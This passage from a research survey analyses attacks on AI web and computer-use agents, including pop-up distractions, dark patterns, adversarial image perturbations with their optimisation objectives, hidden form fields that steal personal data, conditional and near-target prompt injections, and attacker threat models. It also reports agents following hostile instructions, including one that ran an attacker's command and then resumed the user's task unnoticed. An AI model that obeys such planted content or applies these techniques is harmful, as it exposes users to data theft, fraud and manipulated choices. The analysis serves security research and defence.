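The two sides of the first inequality can differ greatly. Suppose an agent always follows one of ten pop-up texts and never follows the other nine. A pop-up chosen at random distracts it 10% of the time, but an attacker who finds the text that works and uses it every time succeeds 100% of the time. The attacker needs 5.5 tries on average to find that text when trying them in random order.

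Suppose the developers improve the agent until it follows only one text in a thousand. The failure rate for ordinary users falls from 10% to 0.1%. The attacker has to search for longer, about 500 tries on average, but still succeeds every time. If the attacker can run their own copy of the agent, those tries may take little effort, and nobody else will see them.

A 10% average can also come from an agent that follows every text one time in ten. No choice of text would then raise the attacker's chances above 10% on a single attempt. Both agents have the same average, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to show each text to an agent repeatedly and report the results text by text, or search for bad cases directly.

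Ma and colleagues did very little searching for an effective attack. A language model wrote the button labels following a set procedure, and the paper doesn't describe testing them on the target and keeping the ones that worked. The 40% figure therefore shows what one quick design achieved against GPT-4o. An attacker with the same access and more patience could well have done better.

### Dark patterns

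Many websites contain dark patterns, also called deceptive patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer users towards something they didn't intend, such as a paid extra that is already ticked at the checkout. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes them from bad design by intent, because bad design comes from inexperience while deceptive patterns exist to serve the owner or designer at the user's expense. Both site owners and advertisers can add them, according to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025).

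Dark patterns fall between benign distraction and attack because their designers choose content for its effect on people rather than agents. The designer picks something close to the *c* that maximises the chance of a human following it. Whether it also works on agents depends on how far they make the same mistakes as people. In this respect a dark pattern resembles a transfer attack, with people in place of the surrogate model on which the attack was developed.

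*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns steered web agents more often than people. The study used 600 purpose-built web tasks containing a dark pattern and another 100 collected from real sites. On the built tasks, the patterns steered agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts (70.8% for GPT-5), compared with 31.0% for people. Removing the patterns from the built pages reduced the rate to zero, and agents then completed nearly every task, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the failures.

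However, an agent attempted each task while the built patterns were being constructed, and the generator used the result to make the pattern harder to avoid. The researchers limited this to one round to avoid fitting the patterns to one agent's behaviour, but even one round is a small step towards attacking agents. This feedback can't explain all of the steering, because the patterns from real sites steered agents in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts.

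*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) came to a different conclusion. The study inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 live consumer sites and compared five agents with 29 people on 313 tasks. It detected no overall difference between agents and people. The people avoided 67.5% of the patterns, GPT-5 avoided 68.3%, and the other agents avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. Of the 29 participants, 25 believed the inserted patterns came from the websites themselves.

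People failed roughly a third of the time in both studies, but GPT-5 was steered in 70.8% of cases in *DECEPTICON* and 31.7% in *SusBench*. The two studies ran GPT-5 in different software, which may explain part of the gap, but the tasks probably explain more. *SusBench* uses fake social proof, such as invented popularity figures, to push an offer that the user never asked about, and GPT-5 fell for it in only 6.7% of cases. In *DECEPTICON*, GPT-5 fell for social proof in 88.6% of cases. Some of its tasks ask the agent to buy the "best" item, and such a vague goal gives the agent a reason to treat popularity as evidence, which it lacks when the offer is irrelevant to its task.

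Subtle patterns worked best in *SusBench*. Agents and people together avoided only 11% of hidden charges and other concealed information, and 29% of preselected options, but 90% of attempts to shame them into accepting. Results also depended on whether the agent read the page's code. The two agents that worked from screenshots alone avoided 65.5% of pop-up advertisements, while those that also read the code avoided at least 93.1%, apparently because it revealed close buttons that were hard to see. The screenshot agents did better on disguised advertisements, avoiding 83.9%. Agents that read the code sometimes received the button without the small label marking it as an advertisement, and the weakest of them avoided 45.2%.

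More capable models are not necessarily safer. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns steered 38.5% of attempts by the smallest model in the Qwen2.5-VL family and 73.7% of attempts by the largest. As with SeeClick, low capability may explain part of this difference, since the smallest model completed only 11.7% of tasks and may often have got stuck before the dark pattern could affect it.

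Varying the reasoning budget gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning instead of 256 raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one case, the model with less reasoning closed a sales pop-up for an air fryer and bought a different one. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the sales message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised product. OpenAI's o3 showed no such trend, so the effect does not hold for every model. Still, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) suggests that more reasoning is unlikely to be enough to protect agents, and can make them more susceptible to nudges that work through reflection.

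Dark patterns may also become more like attacks on agents without anyone intending it. Shops routinely compare page designs and keep the one that sells more. If agents eventually make a large share of purchases, this process will favour designs that get agents to buy, much as an attacker's deliberate search would.

### Whether resistance to clutter carries over

Ma and colleagues also tried to make a model less distractible. They marked the user's goal with a special token and trained the model to prioritize the marked goal. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each of the 3,200 training examples contained three unrelated instructions, one of them marked. The preferred answer carried out the marked instruction, and the rejected answer carried out one of the others. On validation examples of the same kind, the trained model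 picked the right instruction 96.5% of the time.

This helped much less on actual tasks. In the chat scenario, gold actions rose from 31.8% to 40.9% and distracted actions fell from 61.8% to 53.6%. On pop-ups, gold actions barely changed (37.0% to 37.3%) and distracted actions rose slightly (54.3% to 55.7%). Ma and colleagues suggest that the training teaches a model to connect the user's goal with a matching action. The right button in a chat window is often related to the goal, but the right action on a pop-up is to close it, which has no obvious connection with buying a phone or a kettle.

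The trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads only text, so it received written descriptions of the screens. It was not tested on the adversarial pop-ups. Those would have been a hard test, since the rewritten "accept" button is meant to appear to serve the user's goal, and a model trained to look for that connection might be even more likely to click it.

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, leave the agent unchanged and add a second model, an evaluator, that checks each proposed click. They trained the evaluator with a much larger penalty for approving a deceptive click than for blocking a good one. On 200 tasks, an agent based on UI-TARS fell for deceptive elements 23.5% of the time without an evaluator and completed 43.5% of tasks. With a small evaluator, it fell for none but completed only 35.5% of tasks. With a larger evaluator, it was deceived 1.5% of the time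 and completed 58.0%.

That is more encouraging than the preference training, with two reservations. The paper limits agents to three steps per task but reports averages of up to 28.67 steps for unprotected agents, so the gains in task completion are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also tested the evaluator on scenarios from their own benchmark, which were not designed to get past it.

The inequality implies that if ordinary pop-ups often mislead an agent, an attacker can succeed at least as often by copying the most effective of them. But an agent that copes well with clutter will not necessarily resist attacks, because an attacker may still find a pop-up that always misleads it.

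Performance under benign distraction appears to be a limited guide to performance under attack. In Ma and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was less distractible than GLM-4v both at baseline and under attack, but the gap between them shrank from 55 percentage points to 27. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most robust models in *D-GARA*, yet dark patterns steered them in 78.5% and 74.0% of attempts in *DECEPTICON*.

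Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand interruptions better, but their results are mixed: a model with 72 billion parameters scored lower than one with 7 billion. Cuvin and colleagues found the opposite trend with dark patterns, though the contrast is suggestive at best, given these mixed results and the different tasks and software used in the two studies.

An agent may plausibly handle benign distractions well and still be vulnerable to attack, because it can learn to deal with most clutter by closing every box and ignoring every offer, without understanding who wrote the content or why. An attacker who knows about this habit can put the harmful action behind the close button, or place the message in a product description, which the agent has to read. In a proper test, researchers would choose agents with similar scores on benign pop-ups, allow an attacker the same number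 of tries against each, and check whether their scores under attack were also similar.

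## Experiments with altered images: access to the screen and knowledge of the model

Anyone watching the screen could have seen the pop-ups and dark patterns in those experiments. The kettle seller can instead alter the product photograph in a way people can't perceive. The attacker has to compute a change that works, so success depends much more on knowledge of the model than it does with text. Wu and colleagues measured this dependence for web agents in June 2024. The models they attacked are now obsolete, but their method for tracing an attack through an agent is still useful, and later studies have tried stronger attacks on newer models.

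### Two ways to alter a photograph

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. For each task, they picked an image or text that an agent had come across while completing an ordinary task, then wrote a goal for the attacker and a script to check whether it was met. Some goals are to mislead the agent about an item, and others are to make it take an action, such as putting the item in the basket or upvoting a post. The attacker's image takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels.

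An attacker who can edit text writes what they want the agent to read, but one who can edit only the image has to find pixel changes with a similar effect. How they find these changes depends on whether they have the parameters of any part of the agent.

Some agents use a captioning model, which describes each picture on the page in words for the main model. Developers often use open models for this kind of preparatory work, so the attacker may be able to download the captioner. They then choose a text *z* and look for the change δ to the picture *x* that makes the captioner most likely to write it:

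$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/256}\ \log \pi(z\mid x+\delta).$$

Here π is the probability that the captioner assigns to *z* given the altered picture. With the parameters, the attacker can calculate how each pixel value affects this probability. They adjust all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the probability, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. If the search succeeds, the main model receives the attacker's sentence as the description of a kettle.

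If no part of the agent is open, the attacker needs a transfer attack. Wu and colleagues used CLIP, a family of open models that match images with text. Each CLIP model has one encoder for images and another for text. Both turn their input into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the text fits the image. The attacker picks a text *z* that describes what they want the picture to look like and a text *z*⁻ that describes what it should stop looking like, and solves

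$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/256}\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),T_i(z)\big)-\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),T_i(z^-)\big)\Big],$$

where $E_i$ and $T_i$ are the image and text encoders of four CLIP models, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. To pass off a black phone as a white one, *z* would describe a white phone and *z*⁻ a black one. The attacker hopes that a commercial model interprets pictures similarly enough to make the same mistake.

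With this recipe, 71% of GPT-4V's captions for the altered pictures matched the attacker's text. The figure fell to 46% without *z*⁻, and to between 9% and 31% with one CLIP model instead of four. Calculating the change on a small, 180-pixel version of the picture also helped. The researchers think this is because a larger picture gives the search more ways to exploit quirks of the CLIP models that GPT-4V doesn't share.

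### What knowledge of the model buys

Wu and colleagues tried these attacks on agents built on GPT-4o:

| What the attacker alters | How the agent handles pictures | Parameters the attacker has | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Screenshot | None | 40% |
| Image | Open captioner, then screenshot | The captioner's | 31% |
| Image | GPT-4o writes its own captions | None (transfer) | 19% |
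| Image | Screenshot only | None (transfer) | 10% |

The attacker with the captioner's parameters succeeded three times as often as the one in the last row, even though neither knew anything about GPT-4o. But part of this gap comes from the agent's design. The attackers in the last two rows had the same knowledge, yet the success rate nearly doubled when GPT-4o wrote captions. GPT-4o receives the picture by itself when it writes a caption, while in a screenshot the picture is a small part of a crowded page.

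A separate test supports this explanation. The researchers put one altered and three ordinary pictures on a blank background and asked the model to choose the first one that fitted the attacker's description. The attack worked 29% of the time with a 128-pixel picture in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, and 55% of the time with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot. Adding text that described the original picture reduced these rates to 13% and 38%. An agent may therefore be more vulnerable in a phone app that fills the screen with one photograph than on a page of small, well-labelled listings.

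Access to the model's parameters also lets the attacker convey more complex messages. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the captioner attack produces whole sentences of instructions, nearly always in the attacker's exact words. The texts for the CLIP attack are mostly short descriptions of objects and colours. The CLIP attack may convince an agent that a boat is blue, but using it to tell the agent to upvote a post would be much harder.

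The captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4V, the highest rate in the study, but only 31% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize its user's instructions over other text. The wording of the attacks may also have contributed, because the researchers chose the text for their text-access experiments by how well it worked on GPT-4V. If the captions used similar wording, they were also tailored to GPT-4V, and the 31% may understate GPT-4o's vulnerability.

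### Tracing an attack through the agent

An agent with a captioner has at least two places where an attack can fail, and a single success rate doesn't show which one stopped it. Wu and colleagues therefore draw the agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another that uses its output. Every edge *e* has a weight,

$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)],$$

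where *c* is an output that passes along the edge and $p_e$ describes how often each output occurs. AdvIn(*c*) is 1 if a component that followed *c* perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. The weight is thus the highest success rate the attack could still reach if nothing further along is attacked.

In the paper's example, 80% of the captions contain an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal, and the main model follows such captions half the time. The edge from the captioner to the model has a weight of 0.8, because a model that always followed these captions would pursue the attacker's goal 80% of the time. The edge leaving the model has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of its actions can lead to the attacker's goal. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much protection the model provides.

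In the real captioner attack, the weights were 0.92 before GPT-4o and 0.31 after it, so GPT-4o followed about a third of the hostile captions. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the weights were 0.38 and 0.19. The transfer attack produced its intended caption less often, but GPT-4o acted on half of those captions. The captioner attack mostly issued commands and the transfer attack mostly misdescribed the goods, which may explain the difference, since a model can refuse a command more easily than it can doubt a plausible description.

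The graph is most useful when developers add a component. Wu and colleagues tested two common additions. The first is an evaluator, a model that reviews the agent's finished attempt and either accepts it or writes a criticism and has the agent try once more. The second is tree search, in which the main model proposes several actions and another component, the value function, scores them so that the agent can take the best. They controlled whether the attack reached each component by giving that component either the hostile caption or a clean one.

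| Components under attack | With an evaluator | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, with nothing added | 31% | 31% |
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and the addition | 36% | 38% |
| The addition only | 8% | 8% |

An evaluator that the attacker couldn't reach caught some of the hostile attempts. The main model produced a hostile first attempt in 31% of trials, and the evaluator accepted one in 18% of trials. Second attempts added 7 points. When the evaluator also read the hostile caption, it accepted such attempts in 21% of trials, and in another 6% it rejected an attempt with a criticism that steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. Tree search had a similar weakness, because it considers actions that the main model would seldom choose, and a misled value function may give a harmful one the highest score.

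These changes are small. If every rate covers all 200 tasks, adding a component changed the outcome of 10 to 14 tasks. Both designs showed the same pattern, which makes it somewhat more credible, although they shared the tasks, the model and the attack. The pattern also makes sense, because a component that reads the attacker's content gives the attacker another target. In practice, it may be hard to build an evaluator that the attacker can't reach, because an evaluator usually has to look at the page to judge, for example, whether the agent bought the right kettle.

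### Four later attacks

Researchers have since varied which part of the screen the attacker controls and what the attacker wants. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) altered a desktop wallpaper or a picture on social media so that an agent would write out a complete malicious program. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) combined an altered image with hostile text in an attack called CrossInject. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) returned to the seller who wants an agent to choose their product. *AgentHijack* (Liu and colleagues) used a picture on a web page to trigger terminal commands.

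| Study | Region controlled | Model knowledge | New models | New tasks | New screen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One picture, under 5% of the page | The captioner's parameters, or none | Transfer attack works 10–19% of the time on GPT-4o | Not tested; the attack has a separate goal for each task | Alters the picture without using a screenshot |
| Aichberger and colleagues | One patch, about a seventh of the screen | All parameters | Fails on a related model | Works | Works after training on many screens |
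| Wang and colleagues | An image, a document or web page, and the user's command | No parameters; a rough description of the agent | Works in combination with text | Not tested separately | No screen; the agent receives the image directly |
| Seip and Hein | One product photograph | All parameters of the model or its base | Works on most fine-tuned versions, not on two commercial models | Works on reworded requests | Works in new positions among new products |
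| Liu and colleagues | One region of 700 by 500 pixels | All parameters | Not tested | Four harmless tasks, all using a terminal | Fails when the patch moves |

### When the screen or the request changes

An attacker who prepares an image in advance can't know exactly what else will be on the screen. Aichberger and colleagues tested how much this matters on an agent that operates Windows using Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model. The agent's software can run code the model writes, so they searched for pixel changes that would make the model write a particular program of 33 or 52 tokens.

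They first trained each patch on one screenshot and one request. With randomness in the model's output turned off, the patch worked every time on that pair and between 57% and 100% of the time on new requests, but it never worked on a new screenshot. They then trained patches on 12 requests combined with 12 screenshots. These worked every time on new pairs, and still worked 75% to 90% of the time at the highest randomness setting they tried. Training them took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for the single-pair patches.

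The patches also still worked after some changes to the agent. Aichberger and colleagues replaced the screen parser, the component that finds and labels buttons and text, with one that had not been used in training, and the patches worked 40% to 98% of the time. In another test, the agent opened a browser and found the social media site by itself before it encountered the patch. On new screens in this test, the two patches worked 67% and 42% of the time.

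However, the new screens were fairly similar to the old ones. Desktop icons moved around without covering the patch, and different posts appeared in the feed, but the attacker's post always came first. Liu and colleagues tested moving the patch itself. It made the model produce the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials in its training position, but in none of 96 trials across eight other positions nearby.

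Those patches were trained for only one position, so the result doesn't show that every image attack is so fragile. Seip and Hein assume that the seller knows the layout of a grid of five products but can't choose where their photograph appears in it or which products surround it. Because the right place to click changes with the product's position, the attack targets the model's attention instead of one particular click.

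Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes as the model produces its next token. For an output token *t*, let Ψ(*t*, *P*) be the total attention on the seller's photograph and Ψ(*t*, *V*) the total on the whole screenshot. In simplified form, the attack maximises the average of

$$\log\frac{\Psi(t,P)}{\Psi(t,V)}$$

over the output tokens that draw most on the image, over all five positions, and over many sets of competing products. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a 255-step scale, about half the limit that Wu and colleagues set. If the photograph takes most of the attention, the other products have little influence on the choice.

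Across four open models, agents chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time with the altered photograph, compared with 20.7% with the original. The attack therefore added 63 percentage points to a baseline close to chance, which is 20% with five products. Training the image to make the model name the product directly gave a rate of 61.1%, and printing a visible instruction on the photograph gave 35.5%. Rewording the user's request changed the results by about one percentage point at most.

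The effect was weaker on a mock booking site with eight listings, where the average rose from 11.2% to 50.5%. Results there ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL. Both sites were simpler than a real marketplace, which may compress an uploaded photograph before showing it. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression made the attack much less effective, though an attacker who allowed for compression during training recovered much of the lost effectiveness.

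### From output to consequences

The success rates for choosing a kettle and running a program measure very different things. Aichberger and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's output exactly matches the program. The strictest of the three tests that Liu and colleagues use requires a change to the computer itself, and their overall rate of 20.3% on it hides large differences between models:

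| Model | Output contains the command | Software accepts the action | Computer changes as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Each row covers 120 cases, combining 15 attack goals, two kinds of page and four harmless user tasks. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes. UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never carried it out, apparently because it clicked in the wrong places and repeated itself. Its failure to complete the attacks therefore seems to reflect poor execution more than resistance to manipulation.

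All four tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the attack easier because the attacker only had to add a command. An agent shopping for a kettle would have no reason to open a terminal. In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then returned to the user's task, so a user who looked only at the finished work might have noticed nothing.

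The success rate depends as much on the attacker's goal as on the test for success. Seip and Hein also attacked a version of EvoCUA-8B, which chose the product they were promoting between 64% and 75% of the time, even though they allowed only about a quarter as much pixel change. Choosing a product takes one decision, which the user has already asked the agent to make, while running a terminal command takes several steps, any of which can go wrong.

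### When the model changes

The white-box attacks work far less well on models the attacker doesn't have. Aichberger and colleagues trained one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, and it worked at least 92% of the time on each. It failed on the fourth version, although the three included one of the same size and another with the same kind of training.

Seip and Hein had more success with related models. They tested their photographs on four models that other developers had made by fine-tuning, or further training, the models under attack. On three of these, the success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell to 57.8% when the agent wrote out its reasoning and 35.0% when it only gave actions, both well above the 20% expected without an attack. Aichberger's patch may have transferred less well because it had to make the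 model produce dozens of exact tokens, whereas the product photograph only had to influence a choice among five options.

The white-box assumption is less restrictive than it appears, because a seller doesn't need a copy of the finished shopping agent if its developer built it on an open model that anyone can download. The seller may not even need to know which open model the developer used. A single photograph that Seip and Hein trained on three open models at once worked on all three, though it was roughly 5 to 24 points less effective than a photograph made for each model.

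The same approach had almost no effect on two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, where the product's chances stayed within a few points of those for an unaltered photograph. These are small models from two companies, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones, but it doesn't suggest that attacks trained on open models transfer easily.

Seip and Hein also tested a version of the CLIP attack from Wu and colleagues on their four open models. Agents chose the targeted product 19.7% of the time, about the same as with no attack. The test was harder than the original because it allowed half the pixel budget and had a different aim. An agent that sees a black phone as white has a false fact that may settle the user's question, but it has only a weak reason to choose a shirt that looks slightly more desirable than four others. The 10% and 19% rates from 2024 may therefore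 still hold for attacks that misrepresent an object, but they may not apply to newer models.

In CrossInject, Wang and colleagues attacked agents without using their parameters and reported success rates of up to 97%. However, their attacker also put a plainly written instruction in a document or web page and added text to the user's own command, which the kettle seller can't do. The researchers built the agents, a recipe writer and a poetry writer, for the study, and counted an attack as successful if the agent answered an unrelated request, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

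In comparison tests, the plain text instruction alone succeeded in 5.3% to 76.3% of trials, depending on the agent and the task, while an earlier attack that altered only the image never succeeded. In the sentiment task, leaving the image unaltered reduced CrossInject's success by 6 to 28 percentage points, and adding random noise was no better than leaving it unaltered. So a carefully altered image can strengthen a text attack on an unfamiliar model, but these results don't show that it can work without the text.

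Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if hundreds of millions of people used such agents. The calculation is correct if the patch reaches all those people and has the same small chance of working with each. Their results suggest instead that a patch nearly always works on the models it was made for and almost never on others. The number of victims would then depend mainly on how many people who see the picture use an agent built on one of those models. If many developers build on the same open model, an attacker can reach all their users by breaking only that model.

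## Experiments on what the attacker knows about the user

Text attacks rely less on knowledge of the model than altered images do, but the best text may depend on the user's request, which few real attackers can see. For example, a passage promising free delivery on kettles may sway an agent that is buying a kettle but has little effect on one that is checking on an old order.

### Four levels of knowledge

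An attacker's knowledge of the task falls roughly into four levels. The costs in the table are rough judgements based on what each route involves.

| What the attacker knows | How they could find out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the task | No research needed | None, but one text has to work on every agent that reads it |
| What the page is for | Read the page, or use the site as a customer | A few minutes |
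| The exact request | Intercept it, infect the user's device, work for the agent's developer, or get the agent to reveal it | High, and usually illegal |
| The whole conversation and the agent's tools | For the tools, open an account with the same service; for the conversation, keep up the access needed for the request | Low for the tools, high for the conversation |

Published threat models cover the whole range. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies personal agents with long-term memory. Its attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or when the agent will read the planted text, and gets only one attempt, but can first build a similar agent and test drafts on it. The black-box attacker in *WAInjectBench* (2025) also doesn't know the user's request. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) lets the attacker know or infer the task and its main steps, and practice on a comparable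 system. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) gives the attacker the task's context and the public description of the agent's tools. Ma and colleagues' attacker reads the user's message, which is the third level. Entrants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena saw the whole conversation, which is close to the fourth.

An attacker who cannot see the user's request can sometimes get much of the benefit of seeing it, for example by causing the request. Someone who complains to a marketplace about a damaged kettle can expect an agent to read their evidence and decide on a refund. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers in this position, who know which decisions their material may influence but not the exact task.

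An attacker can also attach a condition to the planted instruction, so that it applies only if the user has asked for a certain thing. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a condition can ensure that the attack matches the topic of the user's task. The agent can do this matching because it has read the request. The paper describes a documented case in which text in a spreadsheet took effect only when the user asked about a particular customer. If agents follow conditions reliably, an attacker could cover several likely requests in one text and lose little by not knowing which one the user will make.

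Otherwise, the attacker has to guess. Suppose a text written for one particular request works with probability $s_1$ when the guess is right and $s_0$ when it is wrong, while a general text works with probability $s_g$ whatever the request. If the guess is right with probability *q*, the specific text is the better choice when

$$q\,s_1+(1-q)\,s_0>s_g,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{s_g-s_0}{s_1-s_0},$$

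assuming that $s_1$ is larger than $s_0$. If the three probabilities were 40%, 2% and 10%, for example, the guess would have to be right more than about 21% of the time. The kettle seller should manage that easily, since most agents that open a kettle listing are probably there to choose a kettle. Researchers who pick tasks to fit the attack set *q* to 1, so their success rates estimate only $s_1$.

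### When the user's information is the prize

The attacker in *EIA*, which Liao and colleagues first released in September 2024, is at the second level. The attacker controls the page's code, through a contaminated library or a dishonest developer, but can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier actions, so they can plan only around the site's purpose. They want either one item of personal data, such as an email address, or the whole request. A request to book a flight, for instance, could reveal the date, the route and the traveller's contact details.

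Liao and colleagues took 177 steps from Mind2Web, a public collection of tasks on 137 real websites. Each step involved personal data, and they reconstructed the pages from saved copies. They added to each page either a new form or a copy of the field the agent was about to fill in, with a short text presenting the addition as the right place for that data. The addition was fully transparent, so its text didn't appear in the screenshot. After the agent typed the data into it, a script sent the data to the attacker and removed the addition, so the agent could continue with the real field.

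The agent, SeeAct, chooses each action in two stages:

$$d=\pi_1(i,T,A),\qquad a=\pi_2(i,h,d,T,A).$$

In the first stage, the model sees the screenshot *i*, the user's request *T* and the earlier actions *A*, and writes a description *d* of what to do next, including what to type. In the second, it also receives the page's code *h* and finds the element that matches the description. The researchers tried three models in this role:

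| Model | Correct steps without an attack | One item taken, invisible addition | Whole request taken, invisible addition | Whole request taken, faint addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 70% | 0% | 16% |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

These are the highest rates for each model, and placement made a large difference. The 70% rate came from a copied field directly above the real one. The same kind of copy worked only 4% of the time at the end of the page's code and averaged 38% across eight positions.

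The attacker can steal a single item of information without changing what the agent types. In the first stage, the agent sees an ordinary page and correctly decides, for example, to type the recipient's name into the name field. In the second stage, it finds two elements in the page's code that fit this description, and the attacker only needs it to choose the wrong one.

To steal the user's whole request, an attacker has to influence the first stage, when the agent decides what to type. The agent sees only a screenshot then, so the attack always failed with invisible text. When Liao and colleagues made the text faintly visible, at 20% opacity, GPT-4V typed the whole request in up to 16% of trials, or about 28 of the 177 steps. The other two models still never did, which the researchers attribute to their weaker ability to read text in images and follow instructions. GPT-4V's 0% with invisible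 text was therefore a side effect of SeeAct's design. An agent that reads the page's code while deciding what to type might not have this protection.

This attacker needs to know very little about the user, because a form's labels show what kind of information the agent is about to type. The agent will enter a name in a field labelled "recipient name", so the attacker doesn't need to know the name in advance. The attacker obtains the user's information through the attack, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacker needed it beforehand.

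However, the 70% result adds little to the attacker's power because, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, someone with this control over a page could use ordinary web attacks to collect what people type into particular fields. An attacker who can read the real name field has little need to trick an agent into filling in a false one. The 16% result is more important because the user gives the request to the agent and never types it into the page, so those attacks can't collect it.

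A stolen request would also move the attacker up to the third level. They could then tailor the next page to what the user wants, although *EIA* doesn't test this. It tests only single steps on saved pages where the task calls for personal data, so its rates don't measure how often an agent would give away data over a whole task on a live site.

### Attacks that stay on the user's task

An attacker who knows the task can try to alter it slightly instead of replacing it. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. An attack unrelated to this task might tell the agent to change the account's password, while one that stays on the task might raise the payment to 51 or schedule it a day late. These examples come from the Near-Target Benchmark (NTBench). *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark to test attacks whose intended result closely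 resembles a correct one.

For each task, Gong and colleagues gave a language model a correct answer or next action and asked it for incorrect versions and harmful versions, each with an instruction meant to produce that version. They filtered the results and had experts audit 600 of the remaining versions. The experts confirmed between 86.7% and 98.0% of them, depending on the type.

In the paper, the benchmark's builder has the full task specification, the reference solution and the scoring interfaces. The model that writes the attacks receives the user's request, the surrounding content, the correct answer or next action, and the criteria for a valid alteration. For agent tasks, it also receives descriptions of the tools and relevant facts about the starting state. The attack-writing model has no access to the target model's parameters, but it knows more about the task than an attacker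 at any of the four levels, since even someone reading the whole conversation wouldn't be given the correct next action.

The researchers made three attempts at each point where an agent read the attacker's text. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, at least one attempt succeeded at the following rates:

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful version of the task |
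|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The pattern also held for text tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, followed unrelated instructions in 3.2% of those cases but produced the incorrect answers in 36.7%. A model can thus learn to reject instructions unrelated to the user's task and still be manipulated into doing that task incorrectly.

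The large differences don't measure the value of knowing the task, because the attacks also have different goals. Making a payment a day late may be easier than changing a password, however much the attacker knows. On agent tasks, the success tests differ too. The altered versions need only a matching tool call, while the unrelated attacks must change the state of the simulated service. Gong and colleagues say their comparison doesn't show whether staying on the task would help an attacker with a fixed objective. Many of the incorrect results would be of little use to an attacker. The harmful ones come closer to what a criminal might want, but they succeeded much less often. The tests used text and tool calls, not screenshots.

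*Beyond Instruction Override* gives its attackers less information and more realistic motives. The attackers are buyers, sellers, suppliers or contributors to a software project, and each can write only in places that someone in their role would control. In one case, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's order record authorizes $899.99, and the user has told the agent to rely on the record. The buyer knows that somebody will look at their evidence when settling the dispute, but not how the user will word the request.

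The study has 90 such cases, and the researchers wrote several arguments for the same harmful result in each. The buyer might ask for the larger sum, invent a policy that requires it, or claim that the system can't process anything lower. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models. On average, false claims about the rules, the available options or the current facts worked better than direct requests for the outcome. An attacker who can foresee the decision may therefore not need to give an instruction that departs from the task. But the researchers paired every attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision, because an attacker who didn't know the exact request couldn't ensure that the task would reach it. The 17.0% is therefore another estimate of $s_1$.

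### Requests that suit the attack

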